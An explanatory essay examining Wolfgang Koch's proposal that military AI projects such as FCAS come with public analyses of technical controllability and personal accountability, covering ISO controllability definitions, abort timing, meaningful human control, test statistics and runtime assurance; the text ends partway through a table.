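# Technical controllability and personal accountability in publicly verifiable military AI projects

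## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret sensor data, recommend actions and, in some weapons, carry out parts of an attack without a further human decision. People who design, buy or vote for such systems face the questions of whether anyone can still control the system once it is in use and whether a person answers for what it does. The German defence scientist Wolfgang Koch proposed that military AI projects come with an analysis of both questions that the public can see and check. He made the proposal in a 2020 conference paper and restated it in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-based Defense Systems* (2021), an essay for a German-Israeli dialogue on technology policy. According to the foundation, Koch is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics,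 and teaches computer science at Bonn.

The essay centres on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish programme for a crewed fighter, accompanying drones called remote carriers, and a shared data network called the combat cloud. In September 2019 Airbus and FKIE, which were both developing technology for FCAS, founded an expert panel (the working group) on the responsible use of new technologies in the programme, with Koch as a co-chair. The group aimed to define ethical and legal "guard rails" and build them into the design, according to *Future Combat Air System*, a page by Fraunhofer VVS, Fraunhofer's group of defence and security institutes. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported the end of the joint fighter in June 2026.

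### The proposal and its parts

Koch suggests in the essay that "comprehensive analyses of technical controllability and personal accountability" should typically accompany digitisation projects, "in a publicly visible, transparent, and verifiable manner". He predicts that otherwise the upheaval and expense of AI in defence will "hardly be politically, societally, and financially implemented".

Koch changed his wording between versions, and some of the changes matter. In *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, Koch (2020) asked for "ongoing" analyses and did not yet mention transparency or money. In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) wanted the work to start at a project's "very beginning", but dropped the word "publicly". An analysis done only at the start would miss a software update five years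 later, which an ongoing one should catch. Without "publicly", a closed session of a parliamentary committee might count as visible enough. Koch does not comment on the change, and he may only have been tightening the sentence. He conceded in 2022 that some projects are more problematic than others and that an "exemplary approach" would be appropriate, which seems to mean that only selected projects could get the full analysis. He never says who should do the analyses, although in 2022 he called for third-party audits before a system enters service.

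A system is technically controllable if an authorised controller can observe its state and intervene to change it as intended. An engineer would have to demonstrate this for a particular system under particular conditions, including damage, jamming and cyberattack, and again whenever the software changes.

Personal accountability means that an identifiable person must answer to an authority for what people made or allowed a system to do. This is difficult to assign for an automated weapon because designers, certifiers, mission planners and operators all shape what it does. An analysis would have to establish who decided what, and whether any of them decided enough for blame to be fair. A project can achieve technical controllability or personal accountability without the other. Regulations may require a commander to answer for a drone that nobody can recall, and an operator may have excellent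 control over a system whose makers kept no record of who approved it.

Koch's three adjectives set different requirements. The first is that people can know an analysis exists, the second is that they can read how the analysts reached their result, and the third is that they can test the result for themselves. A ministry that publishes a two-page summary provides only visibility. A claim is publicly verifiable if people outside the project can test it without relying on the project's word. This is much harder to combine with military secrecy, because the conditions under which a weapon fails are what an enemy most wants to know.

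Unlike the moral case for the analyses, the prediction is a claim about how voters, parliaments and treasuries behave. Koch gives no evidence for it, but if it were false, that would not weaken the moral case.

### How automation enters an attack

Armed forces describe an attack as a targeting cycle. They find a possible target, identify and track it, decide whether to strike, strike, assess the effect and begin again. Koch applies a simplified version to one FCAS mission, eliminating enemy air defences. Remote carriers fly ahead with cameras and with receivers that pick up enemy signals. Recognition software marks vehicles on an operator's screen and labels each with a type and a level of certainty. The operator, who must identify each object, can open a dialogue to enlarge the image and see which features led the software to its label and which sensor was decisive. The operator can also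 use the dialogue to check the target against the rules of engagement, the legally binding orders that state when a force may fire in a given mission.

The dialogue is optional, so an operator under stress could confirm target after target without opening it. Koch warns against soldiers approving recommendations merely because they trust the system. *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a May 2020 Fraunhofer VVS position paper that Koch co-wrote, states that the person must be able to understand and judge the entire situation, and that a simple yes or no to a machine's proposal is not enough for effective control.

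Recognition software of this kind is data-driven. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and tune those values until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples. Koch calls such networks "greedy, brittle, and opaque". They need more representative examples than many military applications can supply, and they produce correlations without reasons. An opponent can also mislead a network completely by altering an image in ways too small for a human to notice. In a well-known experiment that Koch cites, a network classified an altered image of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

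Model-based software works from relations that engineers write down, such as how probable a sensor reading is if a given object is present. Rule-based software, which applies fixed conditions, is a simple example. Koch wants explicit models to enclose the neural networks, so that the part nobody can fully inspect stays within limits that people can check. He calls this arrangement "AI in the Box".

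A limit of this sort might forbid automatic attack unless the estimated probability that the target is a combatant exceeds a set value. Koch sees a problem with this, because such a threshold might mean accepting that two in every hundred targets attacked are civilians. He also reports that, on current understanding, other legal principles cannot be written as code, including proportionality, the ban on excessive harm. The box can therefore contain only part of the law of war, and a person has to apply the rest.

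The cycle can run with more or less human involvement, and people disagree about the terms for this. Koch (2021) explains that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, speaks of automation and avoids "autonomy" because the word obscures gradual differences. He finds it absurd to read autonomy as a machine's decision of will. Fraunhofer VVS treats the difference between automatic and autonomous systems as one of the most important in the field, and discourages autonomous systems that target humans directly. Koch and Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, placed the programme on the automated side of this distinction at a working group meeting in March 2023, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*. Little can be inferred from the label, because a fully automated weapon in Koch's sense may fire without anyone approving the shot, which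 many people would call autonomous.

In the wider debate, a system has a human in the loop if it waits for a person to approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it attacks without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. Fraunhofer VVS makes a similar distinction between assistant systems, which produce a picture of the situation and leave the decision to the operator, and supervisory control, in which the operator sets the task and monitors the system while it acts directly on its surroundings.

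Koch thinks both phrases are too narrow. A 2016 German government strategy required a human in the loop for uncrewed aircraft, with operators able to intervene at all times. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, he calls such formulations misleading. He thinks fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms may be justifiable, and in certain situations necessary. Fraunhofer VVS adds that people would still decide whether to use the system at all, and would configure it beforehand so that meaningful human control (real, informed influence over the use of force) remains.

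This moves the human decision from the moment of the strike to an earlier time, perhaps weeks before. Anyone who wants to check for a human in the loop can look for the step where the system waits for approval. It takes far more evidence to show that settings chosen in advance will still match a commander's intention in circumstances the commander did not foresee. Koch therefore needs something like the proposed analyses more than a defender of the simple rule does.

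Koch gives up the simple rule because of the speed of automated combat. Military writers use "hyperwar" for combat in which both sides automate so much that people can no longer direct it in detail, and each side's automation shortens the time the other has to respond. Fraunhofer VVS gives the example of a large swarm of drones, which no defender could stop by having a person select the targets one at a time. Koch calls the hope that treaties could slow this race honourable but unrealistic, since digital technology spreads almost without restriction and also has civilian uses.

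The swarm is a good example for defence against incoming drones but a weaker one for automated attack. In Koch's own air-defence mission, the operator apparently has time to enlarge pictures and query sensors, so time pressure must differ considerably between tasks. An argument that holds for shooting down a swarm therefore does not automatically hold for bombing a radar truck.

### Koch's reasons

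Koch's moral reason, given in the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, is that "the use of technically uncontrollable technology is immoral per se". He writes that an occasional malfunction of AI may have no consequences in some applications, but that military use needs rigorous guarantees. He does not derive the moral claim from anything else, but the missing step is probably in his account of responsibility, which treats a person's free will as the decisive cause of an action. If nobody can influence what a weapon does, its effects no longer come from anyone's will.

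Read strictly, the principle applies to much more than AI. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and fire-and-forget missiles, which find their target with their own sensors after launch, have long been available. In 2020, Koch called it a "perfectly legitimate question" whether weapons that stay under control until impact should replace them. He demands "continuous controllability" but also defends full automation in some situations. These positions are consistent only if control can consist partly of limits that people set beforehand, and he doesn't specify how much of it can.

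Koch's argument for personal accountability starts from a distinction between "somebody" and "something". A person has a mind and a will, while a machine gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it and remains a "something" however sophisticated it becomes. The point about purpose comes from the philosopher Robert Spaemann's reading of Aristotle. Koch notes that the word "responsibility" comes from the courtroom, where a person has to respond to a judge. Responsibility involves someone who bears it, the people for whom that person bears it (own troops, enemy combatants, civilians) and an authority that passes judgement. He concludes that where weapons are fully automated, the design of the whole system must guarantee that a "distinct 'somebody'" is always responsible.

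One can accept the conclusion without accepting the metaphysics of free will behind it, because a court that sentenced a targeting program would deter nobody and give the victims no answer.

Neither argument shows why the analysis should be public. Koch listed God, conscience, superiors and the courts as the authorities to whom people answer, but not the public. A report that only generals and judges could read would meet every requirement discussed so far. He has to draw on the political position of the German armed forces to justify openness.

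The Bundeswehr is a parliamentary army, which means it acts only on specific mandates from the Bundestag, the German parliament, and therefore on behalf of the German people. Its leadership doctrine, Innere Führung (literally "leadership from within"), dates from the 1950s, when Wolf von Baudissin and other planners of the new army wanted to rule out the blind obedience of the Nazi years. Under this doctrine, soldiers are "citizens in uniform" who keep a conscience and share responsibility for the orders they obey. Superiors set the goal, usually with a time frame and the means. Subordinates choose how to reach it and report back so that their superiors can oversee and correct the mission.

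Koch holds that digitisation in defence can succeed only if it fits this doctrine. The doctrine resembles the control of an automated system, in that someone sets a goal and limits, leaves the execution to another, and needs reports in order to intervene. The two differ in who is responsible. A sergeant shares responsibility for a task that an officer delegates, but software cannot, so the officer either keeps all of it or shares it with the people who built and certified the software. That is a good reason to trace decisions back through the whole life of a weapon, as Koch wants.

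The need for a Bundestag mandate is a weaker reason for public checking, because the Bundestag can approve or refuse a deployment without knowing how the software on a remote carrier labels a truck. Koch does not explain why citizens should be able to test the engineering evidence themselves when they could rely on elected deputies who have seen it. The argument is also specific to Germany, while FCAS had two other partner states. Instead of supplying the missing step, Koch predicts that projects without such openness will struggle for support, so his case for making the analysis public depends heavily on a political claim he did not test.

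## What it means for a military system to be technically controllable

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, Koch demands "continuous controllability" without defining it. Fraunhofer's web page *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* also lists technical controllability as a focus. Civilian engineering has an exact definition in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification prepared jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO had fields such as health care and education in mind, but any organisation, including a government agency, can apply the definition. Developers of weapons must also plan for an enemy who is trying to make the controls fail, which hospitals rarely have to do.

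### Two conditions and their vocabulary

ISO defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be a separate piece of software. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled (observation), and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes (intervention). For example, a drone that streams video but ignores commands fails on intervention, while one that obeys commands but whose position nobody knows fails on observation.

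A state is a phase of operation, such as searching, tracking, attacking or returning, which engineers might distinguish for an armed drone. ISO recommends states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that defined operations can bring about. Neural networks make it hard to list every state because nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance. ISO therefore accepts that there may always be states the designers did not identify. For example, an operator's screen may read "tracking" while the software follows a shadow, because the designers never provided a label for that.

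A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for radio signals. The span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose, whereas in management the term means the number of subordinates a manager has. The span of control for calling off an attack includes the abort command and perhaps the steering, but not the camera's zoom. A console with many control points can still lack the one needed in an emergency.

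Control can also change hands, for example when a fighter pilot takes over a remote carrier drone from a ground station. The station releases a set of control points and the pilot takes them over. ISO points out that this handover does not itself apply any control, so the pilot can now redirect the drone but has not yet done so. ISO also counts the time, energy and material used by the handover and any later command, along with their effects on the surroundings. Recalling a drone uses fuel, and the radio signal may reveal the pilot's position. There can also be uncertainty during a transfer, because the drone may not have registered its new controller and the pilot may not know what the drone was just doing.

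A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. ISO counts every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones, so a crew whose screen has frozen has to treat the system as unsafe. Safety is separate from working as specified. In ISO's example, a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but endangers nobody. The reverse case, which is more worrying, can occur with weapons. A missile flying exactly to its programmed coordinates is working as specified, but it is in an unsafe state if a school bus has just stopped there.

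A system is in an out-of-control state if it is unsafe and cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. ISO lists interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems among the causes. A weapon built without an abort function does not meet the intervention condition and so is not controllable, even though its manufacturer could argue that it never failed to execute a "feasible" instruction.

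### Why an abort button may not be enough

A system can meet both conditions on paper and still leave its operator too little time to act. Suppose a weapon has begun an attack that its operator can abort only within the next 12 seconds, because after that the weapon will be too close to the target to turn away. At the start of those 12 seconds, the weapon transmits an image showing that something is wrong. The radio link takes 1 second in each direction. These figures are all invented but not unrealistic.

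| Step | Seconds | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The image travels to the operator | 1 | 1 |
| The operator recognises the problem | 4 | 5 |
| The operator decides to abort | 5 | 10 |
| The command travels to the weapon | 1 | 11 |
| The weapon carries out the abort | 2 | 13 |

The abort succeeds only if the five delays add up to no more than the time available. Here they total 1 + 4 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13 seconds and only 12 are available, so the operator cannot stop the attack. The operator would probably not know this. When the operator presses the button, 2 seconds remain, but the command needs 3 seconds to arrive and take effect.

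A clearer display that cut recognition to 3 seconds would bring the total to 12, leaving no margin. Pressing the operator to decide in 3 seconds would bring it to 11, but would leave less time for the judgement the person is there to provide. An earlier warning is better, because if the image arrived with 20 seconds left, the operator would have 7 to spare. Jamming that slowed the link to 3 seconds each way would raise the total to 17. These delays vary from one occasion to the next, so the average total can fit the window even when many responses come too late.

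Supervising several weapons lengthens the delay. If two warnings arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, the second waits 9 seconds and its abort takes effect after 22. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports a staffing rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A single drone with one camera would need three people and twenty such drones would need 41, which removes much of the reason for automating them.

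The 13-second delay is dangerous because the weapon in the example attacks unless someone objects. If it had to wait for a fresh confirmation, the same delay would make it miss a target but would not kill anyone. But an enemy with a jammer could then prevent every attack, so armed forces have a reason to prefer the more dangerous default.

### Controllability and its neighbours

Reliability is how consistently a system meets its specification. An artillery shell can be extremely reliable without being controllable in flight. An experimental drone that misidentifies half of the objects it detects may be highly controllable if its operator can always stop it in time. Only the reliability of the control channel, meaning the sensors, the link and the abort mechanism, is part of controllability.

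Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a result. A controller can stop a drone without knowing why it turned left, and ISO considers controllability important precisely for techniques whose results cannot be fully explained. Still, Boulanin and colleagues argue that users need to understand a weapon well enough to predict what it will do, though they do not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. When a complex system fails, however, users with shallow knowledge struggle to work out what is going on, a problem engineers call automation surprise. This would lengthen the 4 seconds for recognition in the time budget.

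A person "in the loop" may lack the time, information or authority to change anything. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "too thin" and ask for designs in which people can contest, attribute and interrupt a model's output. Their main concern is that a company supplying an AI model to a military can restrict its uses, update it or withdraw it, and so change what the officer at the console can do. Their example is the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In ISO's terms, the supplier holds control points that the operator may not know about. Wei and Shu argue from principle and report no experiment. Their remedy, a state-owned layer of software around replaceable models, would secure the state's control, but a supplier's refusal could prevent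 an unlawful attack.

Meaningful human control requires more than controllability in some respects and less in others. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36 and finds no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) collects four elements that recur in existing definitions: operators have the training and information to make informed decisions; they can intervene, with enough time to understand what they see; engineers have designed and tested the system to behave predictably; and a framework of accountability covers the system's whole life. Controllability corresponds closely to timely intervention and only partly to the other three.

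Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into design requirements. They built on the notion of guidance control from the philosophy of free will. According to that notion, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for machines:

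- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human somewhere along the chain of design and operation.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a radar but wants to spare civilians, and the enemy then moves the radar next to a hospital. A weapon that homes in on radar signals and cannot detect the hospital does not respond to a fact that is highly relevant to the commander's reasons. It therefore fails the tracking condition unless someone is watching and supplies the missing judgement. The tracing condition requires more than traceable records. A complete log of software versions and commands would not satisfy it if the log led to no person who could bear responsibility.

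A system can be controllable without satisfying these conditions, for instance if its operator can abort any attack but sees no information that would give a reason to. A system may also satisfy them without being controllable in this sense. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea may do what its designers and commander have reason to want, even though nobody could stop a particular shot. The philosophical account therefore allows more automation than its name suggests. It is also harder to test than controllability, because engineers can time an abort but have no comparable way to measure whether a weapon responds to moral reasons.

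### Three systems put to the test

A loitering munition circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. Boulanin and colleagues described such munitions in 2020 as the only real form of offensive autonomous weapon in use, and most were meant to operate under human supervision. If a jammer cuts the radio link in both directions, the munition meets neither of ISO's conditions. If it then keeps searching for targets, it is in an out-of-control state, even if its search software is working perfectly.

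Designers can prepare for a lost link by programming the munition to abandon its attack and crash in an empty field if it receives no signal for, say, ten seconds. ISO recognises automatic changes triggered by a defined condition as a way of reaching an intended state. But nobody could redirect the munition if a tractor drove into the field. Since a safe state excludes loss of control, a strict reading of the definition would also class this munition as out of control. The label therefore covers both a weapon that continues to search for targets and one that abandons its attack, although they pose very different risks to people below. An analysis would have to state both whether the link can fail and what the weapon does afterwards.

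Jamming can also be partial. If operators lose the video but keep the command link, they can no longer observe but can still abort blind. Stopping a weapon safely takes much less information than steering it towards something.

In automatic mode, a missile-defence battery can detect, select and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Armed forces use this mode when the whole sequence is too short for people to act. An operator who needed 13 seconds to respond could not stop a missile that arrives in 8. The operator can still switch the battery to manual or turn it off, so the mode is controllable although the single shot is not. Using that control may be dangerous, since turning the battery off during a raid lets the missiles through. Crews also control the surroundings, for example by warning civilian aircraft over the radio to stay out of the area.

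Taking over late is difficult even when the switch works. In two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries attacked friendly forces. Boulanin and colleagues attribute both to operators who could not regain their grasp of the situation in time. The commander in charge of the batteries described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More human intervention does not guarantee a better outcome either. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which destroyed the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988, as a case of people relying too little on an automated system.

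The third system is a drone with no radio link. It may attack only radar vehicles, within a square of 2 by 2 kilometres, for ten minutes, and then flies home. For those ten minutes no person can observe it or intervene, so it fails both conditions as far as people are concerned. Yet its users know far more about what it might do than they would if it had 400 square kilometres and ten hours. If civilians are equally likely to turn up at any place and time, the larger mission exposes them to 6,000 times the risk (4,000 square-kilometre hours against two-thirds of one). These limits hold only if the drone's position reading is correct. An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could lead it out of the square without triggering an alarm.

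A manufacturer could nevertheless describe this drone as controllable under ISO's definition. ISO treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one providing the AI and one providing the control, and regards the second as the external agent. A separate program on board that watches the drone's position and turns it back at the boundary might therefore count as the controller. This would be a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler component overrides a complex one at set limits. It may be good engineering, but the claim that "the controller can intervene at all times" would be true even though no human could intervene, so an analysis of the kind Koch wants should always name the controller.

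### Do limits set in advance count as control?

Koch's broad reading of meaningful human control allows full automation "if appropriately designed", so on his reading the answer must be yes, at least sometimes. For automated decisions under rules that people have set, Fraunhofer VVS requires that someone be able to evaluate whether the rules are applicable and ethically justifiable in the application at hand. If an evaluation before launch is enough, the ten-minute drone can meet this condition. If the rules must remain applicable throughout the flight, someone has to keep watching, and the broad reading comes close to the narrow one it was supposed to replace.

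In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders authorise a system's actions ahead of time in an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. This is meant for events that are too fast for human thought, such as countermeasures against a missile, or too slow for human attention, such as an underwater vehicle's voyage across a deep ocean at a few knots. Commanders would first work with the system in exercises, trials and simulations, which would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt leaves open which limits a particular weapon would need, and whether such systems can be predictable enough.

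The medical comparison is helpful for understanding deliberation but weaker on consent. Patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk, including civilians who have not agreed to it. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that the patient's written wishes do not fit the situation, but there may be nobody on board a weapon to do the same.

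Hepworth and colleagues go further and want to replace the language of control with the language of command. They draw on mission command, the style of delegation that Koch admires in the Bundeswehr. They argue that constant supervision requires a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack, and that it slows down autonomous systems, which forces buy for their speed. Armies already assign responsibility through command, without expecting a general to steer every soldier.

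Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves. They present the episode as mission command working as it should.

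The example is questionable support for limits set in advance. On an hour's journey, the limit would be 3 minutes and the detour a little over 4, and few people would want the soldier to die to save just over a minute. But the software relaxed the limit when the link failed, which is when the commander had nothing else to rely on. A strike drone with the same logic might leave its permitted area to complete its mission. The proposal would be stronger if it separated limits that the software may relax, such as travel time, from limits that it may never cross, such as the area and the type of target.

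Devitt reports that the ICRC demands effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and circumstances may then change in ways nobody anticipated when setting limits on its use. Boulanin and colleagues add that a weapon that fires whenever its sensor data match a target profile removes the user's freedom to hold back. Even if engineers programmed it to recognise a white flag, it could not show mercy in a situation they had not thought of. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, where people can judge a specific attack.

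This conclusion allows more automation than it first seems to. A commander who looks at current images of the 2-by-2-kilometre square, sets the ten-minute limit and launches is making a judgement about a specific attack at the point of use, whereas an engineer who stored a general list of permitted targets two years earlier is not. Koch's phrase about appropriate design covers both, but only the commander's limits can reasonably be called a form of human control. Even those would stop qualifying as the flight grew longer and the images older.

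Even the commander's limits do not make the drone technically controllable in flight, because that requires someone who can observe it and intervene. The limits restrict the range of things the drone can do, whereas a live abort would let someone stop a particular action. For missile defence over open sea, that range may be narrow enough that an abort adds little control. Over a town it is not, and a working link would add a great deal. People decide where, when and against what the ten-minute drone may attack, but nobody can stop it during those ten minutes.

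## How controllability is tested and rechecked as systems change

Engineers have to test a weapon to find out whether an operator can stop it or a preset boundary will contain it. Under the ISO/IEC specification, control is effective if it works as intended, goes through the right control points and has acceptable side effects. A project can test all of this before a weapon enters service, but a software update or a new enemy jammer can make the results outdated.

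### From the switch to the field

Functional tests check whether each control point works. Engineers list the weapon's states and control points, then try every control in every state. A drone with five states (searching, tracking, attacking, returning and landing) and four control points (abort, pause, change area and hand over) would have 20 combinations to test. For each one, the testers send the command and check whether the drone received it, whether the drone reached the intended state in time, whether the operator's screen showed the new state correctly, and whether anything else changed. An abort that works while the drone is searching may do nothing during an attack, perhaps because the attack software doesn't process new messages.

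Testers also need to know what happens when a change of state fails. ISO/IEC allows a system to return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. This is sensible for a bank's computer, but a weapon may return to attacking if that was its original state.

The testers then repeat all 20 combinations with a slow link, with no video, with no command link and with no link at all. Including the runs with a normal link, this gives 100 cases. When no command can get through, the drone passes if its programmed fallback starts on time.

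Handing a drone from a ground station to a pilot creates further ways to fail. Testers can cut the link halfway through the transfer and check that exactly one controller remains and that both people know who has control. They also need to test people under stress, for example by sending an unannounced warning to a crew that has watched a quiet screen for hours and is busy with something else. Test pilots who know an emergency is coming will probably react faster than ordinary crews. It is therefore useful that Britain's military rulebook for AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), requires developers to involve users in testing, including after software updates and retraining.

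Developers can simulate thousands of attacks that would be too dangerous or expensive to fly, but a simulated radio link fails only in the ways it was programmed to fail. Recognition software may also respond to features of artificial images that people do not notice, such as the way the simulator draws a truck's shadow. JSP 936 requires developers to analyse and mitigate the differences between the test environment and the system that will be used. Field trials add real weather, interference and tired crews, and ideally an opposing team free to try any tactic, but they are few because they are expensive.

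In retrospective validation, analysts go through the logs after use to see when a warning reached the operator, when the operator pressed abort and when the weapon responded. This is the only evidence from real combat, but operators rarely abort, so most missions never test the abort function. Analysts also can't identify attacks that an operator would have stopped with better information unless someone reviews the footage.

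### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the testers run each of the 100 cases 30 times and the drone responds correctly in all 3,000 trials. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

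(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 0.1 per cent or more, this many trials would pass without a failure at most one time in 20.

A rate of 0.1 per cent is not especially low for a weapon. Over 2,000 uses, it would produce two failures on average, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to 0.16 per cent.

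The testers also know less about each case than the total suggests. They tried to abort a dive over a slow link only 30 times, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The 0.1 per cent figure is an average over all 100 cases, so it applies in war only if the cases occur in the same proportions there. A simulator that replays 30 scenarios 100 times each, with identical starting conditions, has carried out only 30 independent trials, not 3,000.

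Even a perfect record applies only to the software and conditions that produced it. An updated version has not been through any trials. The old results may still be relevant if engineers can show that the update did not change the abort function, but confidence then rests on that argument rather than on the 3,000 trials.

Retraining is harder to isolate, because it can change any of the adjustable values in a neural network. A network that learns to recognise a new tank may get worse at recognising ambulances, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining therefore makes earlier test results obsolete. Yet Koch told Dickmann (2026), in an interview for the automotive trade publication Driving Vision News, that continuous retraining is essential because outdated models perform worse.

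Unchanged software can fail when the world around it changes. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report an allegation that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight did not catch the error. If so, the algorithm may have worked just as it did in testing.

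Failure rates estimated from random trials are unreliable against an enemy, because the calculation assumes that nobody is choosing the conditions to cause a failure. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 possible camouflage patterns makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Testing 3,000 patterns at random would have a 74 per cent chance of missing every pattern that causes this mistake. An enemy who finds one can use it every time, so the average failure rate no longer predicts how often the software will fail.

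Koch's 2020 request for "ongoing" analyses is therefore better than his later emphasis on a project's beginning.

### Runtime assurance and "AI in the Box"

Engineers cannot test a neural network on every possible input, so they may prefer to build a simpler safeguard around it and test that. In runtime assurance, a monitor compares the system's behaviour with set limits, and a switch transfers control to a backup if the system is about to cross one. The backup can be simple, such as a routine that flies a drone home. Engineers can then retrain the network without changing the parts that enforce the limits.

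The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second, needs 200 metres to turn round and may be up to 30 metres from the position its sensors report. If the monitor checks the position every half second, the drone can travel 25 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch at least 200 + 30 + 25 = 255 metres before the boundary. Engineers can test these numbers thoroughly, but they cannot test every picture the camera might capture.

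The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested machine-learning software in 21 flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, between December 2022 and September 2023. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The machine-learning software flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. A separate system on the X-62A disengages experimental software when the aircraft exceeds preset limits, and pilots on board could also switch the software off. DARPA reported in 2024 that the pilots did not have to switch it off in any of the dogfights.

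The flights showed that a team can change such software quickly and still fly it safely under supervision, but they are weak evidence of the software's reliability. Even if the software had never changed and every flight had included a dogfight, 21 flights without a failure would only put the failure rate per flight below about 13 per cent.

Better evidence comes from an older system that overrides human pilots. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the last chance to avoid the ground is about to pass, the software rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. But its task is unusually well suited to automation, because terrain is fixed and pilots almost never want to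 fly into it.

Koch's "AI in the Box" has the same purpose. An early German account (FCAS Forum, 2019) calls for every AI to have a capacity for "self-criticism". In engineering terms, this presumably means a reliable signal that a result is doubtful. A network can hardly provide this signal alone, since the network in Koch's panda example was highly confident when it was wrong. An explicit model outside the network might provide it by checking the network's results. If the network labels an object as a tank, the model can check whether the object is the right size, or is moving faster than any tank can. Koch's models seem to work alongside the network continuously, whereas a runtime monitor takes over only near a limit.

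Both designs work only for limits that somebody can write down and sensors can measure. A boundary monitor can keep a drone inside its square, but it cannot detect whether a school bus has driven in. The monitor also needs its own source of position data, so that a false satellite signal cannot give both it and the drone the wrong position.

### Assurance cases and when to recheck

Even with thousands of test results, showing that a weapon is controllable takes a structured argument that links claims about safety to the evidence for them. This argument is called an assurance case. For the drone, the main claim might be that a trained operator can abort an attack until 12 seconds before impact, using version 4.2 of the software, in open country. This depends on smaller claims about the radio link, the display, the operator's reaction and the drone's response. Each smaller claim needs test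 results and rests on assumptions, such as that no jammer is stronger than those in the trials.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, bases the whole assurance process on such claims. It divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, and the evidence ranges from the origin of training data to reports on cybersecurity tests. The structure is most useful during maintenance. If the enemy fields a stronger jammer, engineers can see which claims assumed weaker jamming and repeat the tests that supported them.

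An analysis of the drone could specify in advance what should set off a recheck:

| Change | What it undermines | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
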